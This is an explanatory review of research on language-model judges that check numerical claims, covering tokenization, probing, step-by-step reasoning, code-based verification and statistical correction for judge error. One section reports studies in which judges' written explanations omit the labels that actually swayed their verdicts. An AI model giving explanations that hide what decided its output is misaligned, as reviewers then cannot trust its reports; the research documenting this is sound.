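The tests of OpenAI's models on the Chinese documents date from May 2025, so they are a poor guide to current judges. On a smaller English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 found half of the 198 errors, and 57% of its reports were correct. He and colleagues don't give separate scores for calculation errors in that set, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 is as good at finding errors that don't look wrong as errors that do.

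### A judge with the correct workbook beside it

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a judge of financial spreadsheets. In this benchmark, AI agents build complete workbooks, for example to value a company before an acquisition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each workbook on the accuracy of its results, the quality of its formulas and its formatting. To test the judge, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues inserted mistakes into correct workbooks for seven tasks.

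| | Mistakes inserted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as a wrong result or sign | 11 | 11 |
| Formulas, such as a range that omits a row | 22 | 20 |
| Format, such as inconsistent colours | 21 | 19 |

The judge caught 50 of the 54 mistakes. Two of the four it missed were errors in absolute references, which keep a formula referring to the same cell when someone copies it. Such an error can leave every current number correct and cause problems only later.

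But the judge also saw a reference workbook with the correct solution, and the altered workbooks were made from correct solutions. It could have caught all 11 accuracy errors by comparing two nearly identical files. Comparing files is a sensible way to grade when a correct solution exists, but it doesn't show that the judge can recalculate a result. A stricter test would insert the same mistakes into a correct workbook that uses a different method from the reference.

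Workbooks built by AI agents come closer to that, because they often differ from the reference in layout and method. Experts assessed 24 of these workbooks, giving one judgement per criterion for each workbook, 408 in total. The LLM judge's balanced accuracy against those judgements was 0.88. Most of the criteria concern formulas and format. For 21 of the 24 workbooks, the judge agreed with the experts on whether the final calculations were correct.

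In one workbook, an agent had to add up a company's earnings over the last four quarters but chose a window that was off by one quarter. Earnings varied so little between quarters that the answer still came out as expected. The judge failed the workbook anyway and noted that the logical error had not affected the answers. Comparing final values with the reference could not have revealed the mistake, so the judge must have examined the formulas, at least in this case.

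## How language models compare numbers and explain their verdicts

A language model receives "4999" as text, not as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of values it can calculate with. Whether a judge detects a wrong figure depends partly on whether this conversion preserves the digits, the approximate size, or both.

### How a figure becomes tokens

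Llama 3 and OLMo 2 encode 578 as a single token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split it into 5, 7 and 8 (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026). Grouping digits can obscure the size of longer numbers. Tokenizers like those of the GPT models split digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Both start with the same token, although the second number is about ten times the first. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which grouping from the right, or using single digits, improved arithmetic.

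Commas have a similar effect, because they separate 12,345 into 12 and 345. A judge may therefore receive quite different tokens for "12345" in a claim and "12,345" in a table. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models calculated at least as accurately with correctly placed commas as with plain digits, but other formats generally lowered accuracy.

To find out why tokenization matters, Baeumel and colleagues trained tiny models to add three-digit numbers. Models that read and wrote separate digits got every test sum right, while models that read and wrote whole numbers got 85% right, even in their best runs. The researchers attribute the gap to how a model writes its answer, since a model that writes 578 in one step must produce all three digits at once. But in their best runs, models that read separate digits and wrote whole numbers got 99% right, so how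 a model reads a number evidently mattered too. A judge that answers only "true" or "false" writes no digits, so writing them could affect its verdicts only through what it learned in training.

Researchers rarely report how models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned it, while 83 compared models that split numbers differently without saying so. Part of the difference between a Llama judge and a Qwen judge could come from their tokenizers.

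### Close as strings or close as quantities

The numbers 4,999 and 5,001 are only 2 apart but have no digits in common, while 5,001 and 9,001 are 4,000 apart and differ in one digit. Two simple measures capture this. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For size, a useful measure is

d = 1 − (smaller number / larger number),

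which is 0 for equal numbers and approaches 1 as the ratio between them grows.

Suppose the correct figure is 5,001. One judge accepts any figure that differs from it by at most one character, and another accepts any figure within 1% of it.

| Claimed figure | Levenshtein distance | d | Judge that compares strings | Judge that compares sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 | 4 | 0.0004 | Rejects | Accepts |
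| 9,001 | 1 | 0.44 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 5,002 | 1 | 0.0002 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2,748 | 4 | 0.45 | Rejects | Rejects |

A judge that compares numbers as strings can miss very large errors, such as a wrong first digit, a dropped zero (501), a minus sign, or "billion" in place of "million". It would also reject 5,000 as a rounded version of 4,999.6. A judge that compares numbers by size misses small errors, which is harmless in a rough estimate but not in accounts that have to balance. Its detection rate should rise with the size of the error, while the string-comparing judge's rate should depend on how many characters changed.

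The untuned Qwen3 8B model in Aarnes and Setty's tests looks more like the second judge, because it missed small errors more often than large ones. But in one of their examples, a model without fine-tuning accepted a claim that US unemployment was "six percent" when the evidence gave 3.5%. Those figures aren't close as strings or as quantities, so the model was probably responding to the rest of the claim, which matched the evidence.

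In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. On average, closeness in size alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, closeness as strings alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Marking the numbers as integers, for example by writing int(785), lowered the share explained by closeness as strings to 16%, and marking them as text raised it to 31%.

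They then tested whether this affects decisions. A model had to choose which of two test tubes had a chemical concentration closer to a target, for example 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. The wrong tube's concentration always differed from the target in only the first digit.

| Wrong choices | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 19% |
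| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The smaller Llama's 47% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it isn't clear that shared digits misled it. A control in which both tubes shared equally many digits with the target would help test this. More surprisingly, GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, even though closeness as strings explained 36% of the variation in its similarity ratings, against 11% for Llama 3.1 70B. "How similar are 785 and 685?" has no single right answer, and a model may partly compare digits when answering it but not when choosing a quantity. A judge that rates a candidate's similarity to a reference could therefore be more easily misled by shared digits than one that decides whether a figure is correct.

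### Digits and magnitude inside the model

A model processes tokens in a series of layers, and the values it computes at each layer are its activations. Researchers often study activations with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used probes that place each digit t on a circle, at the point

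(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

so that 9 sits next to 0. With one probe per digit, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they tried to recover the whole number from a single circle, they succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Llama's mistakes had the same digit-by-digit pattern. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. If the correct sum is 833, for example, 823 is a more likely mistake than 834. When asked for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if the units differed, 3% if the tens differed and 8% if the hundreds differed. If it had been comparing approximate sizes, the hundreds should have been easiest.

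Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but other representations probably do too.

Both models are small, but there is some evidence from larger ones. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) could read a number's last digit almost perfectly from the initial token values of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. They also found that older networks can have a strong pattern that repeats every ten numbers even when the last digit can't be read from them. Even a simple count of how often each number appears in ordinary text has this pattern, so finding it in a model doesn't show that the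 model can use it.

Models also represent a number's approximate size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), a probe estimated numbers from Mistral 7B's activations with a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. An estimate 2.3% off would be enough to tell 66.7% from 76.6%. One 19% off might not be, though the model could still tell the two numbers apart by their digits.

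Yuchi and colleagues also asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, although the right answer could be read from their activations with probes at least 93% of the time. This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on the task and the models were given only one example in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' own answers were 92% correct on average. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without fine-tuning, and its errors were especially common when the two numbers were close. A judge comparing a paper's text with its tables could easily encounter this mix of notations.

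Yuchi and colleagues found no errors when both numbers used the same notation. Levy and Geva found some, but they used an earlier version of Llama, a different prompt and pairs of numbers chosen to differ in a single digit.

### What step-by-step reasoning adds

A judge that reasons in writing can copy values from the table, write out each step of its calculation, and reread each result before giving a verdict. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) offers a possible explanation of why this helps.

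Researchers gave four small models short worked solutions and asked them to judge immediately whether each was valid. The models often detected an error when two figures disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." But when the same error appeared twice ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), Qwen2.5 1.5B classified only 12% of the test pairs correctly, although it always computed the sum correctly when asked. Its verdict depended heavily on a few components in the middle layers that check whether the digits in two places match. The researchers call these components consistency heads. The correct sum became readable only in later layers, apparently too late for the check to use it.

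Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points when the researchers copied activations from layer 22, where the sum was available, back into layer 1. Writing "5 + 8 = 13" before the verdict may have a similar effect, because the sum then enters the first layer as text. The experiment used only single-digit addition, and nobody has shown that larger judges have the same problem.

Evidence suggests that models check numbers more accurately when they reason first. Qwen3-14B caught almost no calculation errors in Chinese financial documents when it didn't reason first. The newer reasoning models in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* rejected nearly all maths solutions with a wrong final answer, but the paper didn't compare this with their performance when reasoning was turned off.

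However, letting a judge reason doesn't guarantee that it will catch wrong numbers. Aarnes and Setty ran their Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and the untuned 32B version still accepted 14% of the claims with a random wrong number, about as many as the 8B version (13%). It rejected more of the claims with wrong number words (79%, compared with 70% for the 8B). In tests of judging that weren't about numbers, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that small Qwen3 models were more accurate with reasoning on, even when the versions without it had worked examples, a rubric or a reference answer. They were also about 6% more consistent when the prompt contained biasing cues.

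Models can also use the wrong figures when they reason. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint" in a question about the profit on a house. One such sentence lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7%. When the added text was twice as long as the problem, accuracy fell to 93.9%, more than doubling o3's original error rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 89% to 57%. Single sentences without numbers did little harm to most models. The models were solving problems instead of judging answers, but a judge checking a claim against a large table faces a similar difficulty, because nearly every figure in the table is irrelevant to that claim.

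### Whether a written explanation shows a check

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers to everyday questions, or between two short stories, and explain each choice. The prompt labelled each text with a date or a type of author, and none of the explanations mentioned a label. On 100 pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped, the same shift as in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Gemini's preference for newer answers was about half as large. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 times when it was labelled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44 times when those labels were swapped.

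For most pairs, the explanations may have been right to omit the label, because it made no difference to the choice. But reversing the dates must have changed GPT-4o's choice for at least 30 pairs, and the explanations for those pairs omitted a deciding factor. With only 100 pairs, some of the smaller effects, at 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance.

The prompt asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the judge had probably committed to a choice before it wrote any explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter method for judging summaries, in which the reasoning comes first. The judge writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't edit. The paper reports that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels than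 its other prompts did.

For a numerical claim, the notes would contain the values the judge used, where it found them, and the result of its calculation. A reader can check each of these against the table, so such notes are far more useful than a statement that "the figures are consistent with the data". Writing the reasoning before the decision isn't enough by itself, though. The small verifier in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* did this, and one of its common failures was a confident justification that the document didn't support.

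A judge's notes can be correct without being the basis for its verdict. One way to test this is to change 66.7% in the notes to 57.9%, let the judge continue from there, and see whether it now rejects the claim. Explanations are better evidence when they reveal a shortcut, as when Claude Sonnet 4 cited the odd decimals in altered accounts. If a judge relied on those decimals without mentioning them, its explanations would look like ordinary checking.

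### Reading and editing a judge's activations

No study seems to have traced a judge's verdict on a numerical claim back to the figures in its source data. Two 2026 studies examined the internal workings of judges for other purposes, and their methods could be adapted to do this.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared activations for the same answer with and without a biasing cue, such as the prefix "GPT-2:" or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. In three open models, the difference pointed in a consistent direction for each type of cue. Adding a multiple of this direction to a judge's activations,

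h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation, v the direction and α the strength, made the judge score a clean answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from the activations for a biased answer restored the original score. Random directions of the same length had about a tenth of the effect or less. The researchers don't claim that this is how the bias normally arises, only that the direction is enough to produce it.

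They also used these directions to predict when a judge would score an answer too low. On three benchmarks not used for training, the predictor ranked a failed judgement as riskier than a sound one 82% of the time, versus about 63% for a method that used only the text. None of the seven cues involved wrong numbers, and the main tests used prompts without step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the predictor could give a similarly useful warning about figures the judge had not checked.

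In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information for the right one. They used LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 open models agreed with human labels 46% of the time, while probes trained on the models' activations agreed 85% of the time. Much of the probes' advantage came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 80% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and similar features, the probes still scored 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

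But the probes had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Checking a single numerical claim is closer to that task, so reading activations may help less there. The decision also formed later in rubric scoring, in the last tenth of the network, whereas when judges compared two answers, editing activations a little over halfway through could already change the verdict. If judges also decide late when checking numbers, the result of a calculation might be ready in time to inform the verdict, unlike in the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied.

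Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can find some information in a judge's activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but not the third. Similarly, a probe that finds the correct growth rate in a judge's activations would not show that the verdict depends on it.

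*The Validation Gap* comes closest to establishing the third for numbers, but its models were given only a sum and an answer, with no source data. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* also reversed many mistaken approvals by replacing a model's internal representation of the correct answer, again without a table or document to check. Researchers could run an experiment with source data using the quarterly sales table and the claim of a 66.7% rise. They would run an open model once with third-quarter sales of 90, which makes the claim true, and once with 100, which makes it false. They would then copy the activations for that cell from the second run into the first. If the verdict changed to "false", it must depend on the cell. Repeating this with the activations where the model calculates the percentage would show whether the verdict also depends on the calculation.

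## Using code to check the numbers and correcting for judge error

A program with access to the sales table will calculate a rise of 66.67% every time, so there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to a language model. But the program can't determine which cells to use from the sentence "sales rose 66.7% from the third quarter to the fourth". It makes sense for the model to turn the sentence into a structured record and for code to do the rest.

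| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sales |
| From | Third quarter |
| To | Fourth quarter |
| Calculation | Percentage change |
| Stated value | 66.7 |
| Precision | One decimal |

The code uses this record to find the two cells, calculate the change and compare it with the claim. The model can still fill in the record wrongly, but anyone who doubts the verdict can check the record against the sentence in a few seconds.

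### Tying each number to a source

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) builds a simple version of this check into the software that displays an answer. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, uses the example of a chat assistant that answers questions using the Bank's statistics.

1. The assistant requests data, and the database returns a record with an ID, a country, a year and a value. For economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, the value is 5.69201612823412%.
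2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that contains the record's ID.
3. Before the answer appears on screen, a separate program finds the record with that ID and compares the two numbers.
4. The screen shows a mark beside the number if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

In the example, the model wrote 5.69% and the program added a warning, because its policy required exact equality. A policy that allowed rounding to two decimals would have accepted the same answer. Other policies allow scale words such as "thousand", or approximate values if the text includes a word like "about". For approximate values, the number shown must lie within

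v ± max(δ, ρ|v|),

where v is the value in the record, δ a fixed margin and ρ a relative one. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, "about 5.5%" would pass and "5.5%" would not. *NumPert* had no such rule for its approximations.

The rounding policy, though, rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% would match a true 5.7%, because both round to 6. Rounding only the source value, to as many decimals as the text shows, would prevent this false match.

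The model can't get a number marked by writing a tick, because the display program decides which numbers are marked. But the program checks only the number, not the sentence around it. In the example, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although Solatorio describes the World Bank's figure as the official one. The program would also approve 5.69% in a sentence about Indonesia, as long as the tag pointed to the Philippine record.

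The protocol covers only values the database supplies. A growth rate the model calculated from 90 and 150 would get no mark, and Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work. The paper also gives no figures for how often models tag their numbers correctly. The protocol relies on the writer to tag the numbers, so a judge that receives a finished report without tags has to link each number to its source itself, which is often the hard part.

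### When the data are too large to read

Many claims depend on far more data than a model can take in at once. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) collects 80 databases on subjects from school enrolment to Formula 1. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million rows, or about 110 million tokens as text. The long-context models cited in the paper can read one or two million tokens.

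The researchers started from existing questions paired with expert-written queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. They ran each query to get the right answer. GPT-5 then wrote claims that agreed with the answer, contradicted it, or could not be confirmed or refuted from the database. Three smaller models checked the claims, and the researchers discarded about 14% of them.

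The researchers tested 30 models, each of which could run up to 20 queries per claim. GPT-5 mini did best, labeling 82.7% of claims correctly. Without the database it got 36.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so memory helped little. More than half of the models scored below 55%. The models were small open ones and cheaper commercial ones, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so today's best models would probably do better.

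Most of GPT-5 mini's errors must have come from queries that ran but retrieved the wrong data, or from misinterpreting the results. About 93% of its queries ran successfully, and the failed ones were about as common among its correct verdicts as among its mistakes.

These errors fell mainly on true claims. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95% of contradicted claims but only 75% of true ones. It almost never answered "not enough information" when the database had the answer, so it must have rejected nearly a quarter of the true claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. A mistaken query would produce this pattern, because its result will usually differ from the claimed value whether the claim is true or false.

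GPT-5 mini also gave a verdict on 22% of the claims the data couldn't settle. A Qwen3 model made the opposite mistake and answered "not enough information" for about half of the claims it could have checked.

### Judges that run code

Giving a judge a calculator helps less than one might expect. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) let judges search the web and run code when choosing the better of two answers. A language model first decided which tools suited the answers. On hard programming problems, running code raised a GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy from 31% to 71%. The judge had scored below chance because it preferred GPT-4's faulty programs to correct ones, and running the programs exposed the faults.

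On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, where guessing gives 50%. A GPT-4o judge with no tools did better, using a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first. Findeis and colleagues don't explain the poor result, but a model that misunderstands a word problem will probably write code for the wrong calculation. They also inspected 30 mistakes on general tasks. In 9 the system had picked the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

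Training can help a judge make better use of code. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen3 models to write and run Python while judging. In training, a correct verdict earned full reward only if the output followed the required format and the code ran without errors in at most three attempts. Otherwise it earned a tenth. These are the results for the 8B model when it chose between two answers:

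| Accuracy (%) | No code | Code without training | Trained to use code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Following exact instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Average of five tests | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

The researchers conclude that code alone gives almost no benefit, which is true of the average but not of maths. The last column also includes the effect of training in general. A 7B judge trained to reason only in text scored 91.2% on the same maths test, so code may add only a few points. In a fairer comparison, a judge trained on the same data but without code did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on chat and safety.

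In one example, a letter had to be written in all capitals and contain at least 40 O's. The trained judge's code counted 58 in one answer and 60 in the other, then found that the second wasn't all in capitals. The untrained model counted without code, got 23 and 20, and preferred the second answer because it supposedly had more. Code is ideal for counting because the instruction needs no interpretation.

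### Right sums for the wrong question

Claims about data usually leave more open. These examples use quarterly sales of 100, 120, 90 and 150:

| Problem | Claim | What the code works out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | Sales rose 66.7% from the third quarter to the fourth | The rise from the second quarter, 25% | False |
| Misread claim | Sales rose by at least 60% from the third quarter to the fourth | Whether the rise is exactly 60% | False |
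| Unstated definition | Quarterly growth averaged 20.6% | The constant rate that turns 100 into 150, 14.5% | False |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the first two claims are true. The third is true if "averaged" refers to the simple mean of +20%, −25% and +66.7%, so code can't verify it until someone chooses a definition. A good judge would report the result under each definition.

One example in ClaimDB has a similar problem. The original question asks which Californian cities have the fewest students in grades 1 to 12, but the claim GPT-5 wrote from the answer refers to "K-12" enrolment, which normally includes kindergarten. A judge that counted kindergarten pupils could get a different list of cities, and the benchmark would mark the judge wrong.

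A judge can also err by checking only the part of a claim that the database covers. Theologitis and colleagues discuss two claims by US presidents. Joe Biden said in 2023 that inflation was close to 3%, the lowest among leading economies, and Donald Trump said in 2025 that Washington, D.C. had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate found anywhere. The researchers suggest checking the first against US price tables and the second against the city's crime records. But the price tables don't cover other countries, and the crime records give neither Washington's population nor other cities' murder rates. Even with a good query, a judge that confirmed the 3% figure would be wrong to accept Biden's whole claim.

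### What to ask a judge

Code can also show whether a judge measures what its user cares about. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) compared judges with a program that gives exact answers. Both assessed explanations of why a rule-based system, such as a benefits agency, had turned down a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its savings, reapply and be turned down again.

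The program tested whether any change to the facts cited in each explanation would reverse the decision. Three judges then each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether acting on them would work, and how good the explanation was overall.

The paper uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate useful explanations from useless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two useful explanations get 5 and 3, and two useless ones get 4 and 2. The useful explanation has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

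| Judge | Reasons rated 4 or 5 for truth | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would acting on them work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Judge error doesn't fully explain the low scores in the third column. The family's assets really were too high, so a judge asked whether that reason is true should answer yes. But the same ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a genuine reason from those that didn't (0.54 to 0.56).

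Asking about the outcome worked very well for GPT-6 Luna but much less well for Qwen, whose overall quality ratings were more informative. All three judges approved most explanations when asked whether they were true, so those answers could not distinguish the judges. Choosing which judge to use and which question to ask required the exact program. Asking several questions at once also affected the ratings. When Arunkumar put one question in each prompt, Luna's AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, while its AUROC for the outcome hardly changed.

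The program used a language model to list the facts in each explanation, but the result was the same for 95% of a sample of 200 when a person made the lists. The test also required no arithmetic, because the rules had already turned amounts into categories such as "above the limit". For numerical claims, the equivalent would be to replace "Is this paragraph accurate?" with "What growth rate do you get from the table, and does it round to the one stated?" This would probably help, but the study didn't test it.

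### The share of flags that are real

Someone who uses a judge needs to know how many of its flags point to real errors. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong, r the judge's recall, and s the share of correct claims that it leaves unflagged, so that its false positive rate is 1 − s. It flags pr of all claims rightly and (1 − p)(1 − s) wrongly. The share of flags that are real is therefore

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

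Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, so p is 5%. The counts here are rounded:

| Recall | False positive rate | Real errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 50 | 905 | 5.2% |
| 79% | 8.2% | 40 | 78 | 34% |
| 79% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |

The first row uses GPT-4.1's error rates on company accounts. The model's flags are nearly worthless, because a flagged claim is wrong 5.2% of the time, compared with 5% for a claim picked at random.

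The second row uses Claude Sonnet 4's recall on the rounded accounts. Claude had no false positives there, so the 8.2% false-positive rate is a pessimistic assumption, the upper end of the 95% interval that Panda used. For a judge with no false positives among n clean statements, this limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). Lowering it to 1%, as in the third row, would take about 380 clean statements with no false positives. Until then, anywhere from one-third to all of Claude's flags could be real errors.

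The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. If half of the claims were wrong, the judge in the second row would be right about 91% of its flags. Many test sets contain that many errors on purpose, so their results can make a judge's flags look much more reliable than they would be in a carefully prepared report. False flags waste a reviewer's time, and they can also make the report worse if software sends them straight back to the writer. A blind judge's feedback led models to break requirements they had already met.

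### Estimating the true error rate

Sometimes nobody needs to find the individual errors. A company comparing two report-writing systems may only want to know what share of each system's claims is wrong. The share that the judge flags, q, is a poor estimate, because it leaves out missed errors and includes false alarms:

q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − s).

Solving for p gives the correction

p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

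Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10 flags 33 of 200 claims, or 16.5%. Its specificity is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so the corrected rate is (0.165 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.065/0.65, which is 10%, or 20 claims. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for inaccurate medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with recall and specificity estimated from a sample that people have labelled.

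The denominator, r + s − 1, is Youden's J. Collot and colleagues show that it measures the fraction of a real difference that shows up in the judge's verdicts. When J is 0.65, a 10-point fall in the true error rate lowers the flagged share by only 6.5 points.

A judge that flags everything has r = 1, s = 0 and q = 1, so the formula gives 0/0. Its verdicts are the same whether 1% or 90% of the claims are wrong, so no correction can recover the true share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore describes the method as assuming that the judge does better than guessing.

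A judge that flags nearly everything is almost as bad. GPT-4.1's J on the accounts was about 0.047. If 5% of the statements were wrong, GPT-4.1 would flag about 95.6% of all statements. If chance raised the flagged share to 96.6%, the corrected error rate would rise from 5% to about 26%, and if chance lowered the share to 94.6%, the corrected rate would be negative.

Even with a decent judge, the estimate can be very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

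[q(1 − q)/n + p²r(1 − r)/a + (1 − p)²s(1 − s)/b] / (r + s − 1)²,

where n is the number of claims judged, and a and b are the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge above assesses a very large set of claims, and its error rates come from 100 wrong and 100 correct ones. The estimate is then 10%, give or take 8 points. Labelling 20 wrong and 180 correct claims instead would narrow that to about 7 points, because when errors are rare most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

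*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments in each pair were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. Even with a judge this good, the correction can matter a lot. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be only about 2.2%.

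All of this assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in use as on the labelled sample. Claude Sonnet 4's recall, for example, fell from 100% to 79% without the stray decimals. If there were no false alarms, someone who used the 100% figure for realistic accounts would estimate a true error rate of 5% as just under 4%.

Comparisons between systems are easier to get wrong, because a judge may spot one system's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model to both, one of the biology comparisons showed the wrong model as more accurate,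 with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, sharing error rates could make comparisons worse than leaving them uncorrected. Each system therefore needs its own labelled sample, unless someone has shown that the judge's error rates are similar for both.

An alternative method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

p = h + λ(q − c).

Here h is the share of the labelled sample that people found wrong, c is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If people find 10% of the sample wrong, and the judge flags 16% of the sample (c) and 18% of the full set (q), a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 11%. If the judge flags everything, q and c are both 1, so the estimate equals h.

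PPI++ stayed reliable with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations. But Lee and colleagues point out that methods like this can give wrong estimates if the labelled sample differs from the full set, for example because someone added errors to it. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same in both sets.

Both methods need labels, and code can produce thousands of them for simple numerical claims with little effort. But the judge's error rates on those claims may not apply to claims that code can't check, which are often the ones people most need a judge for.
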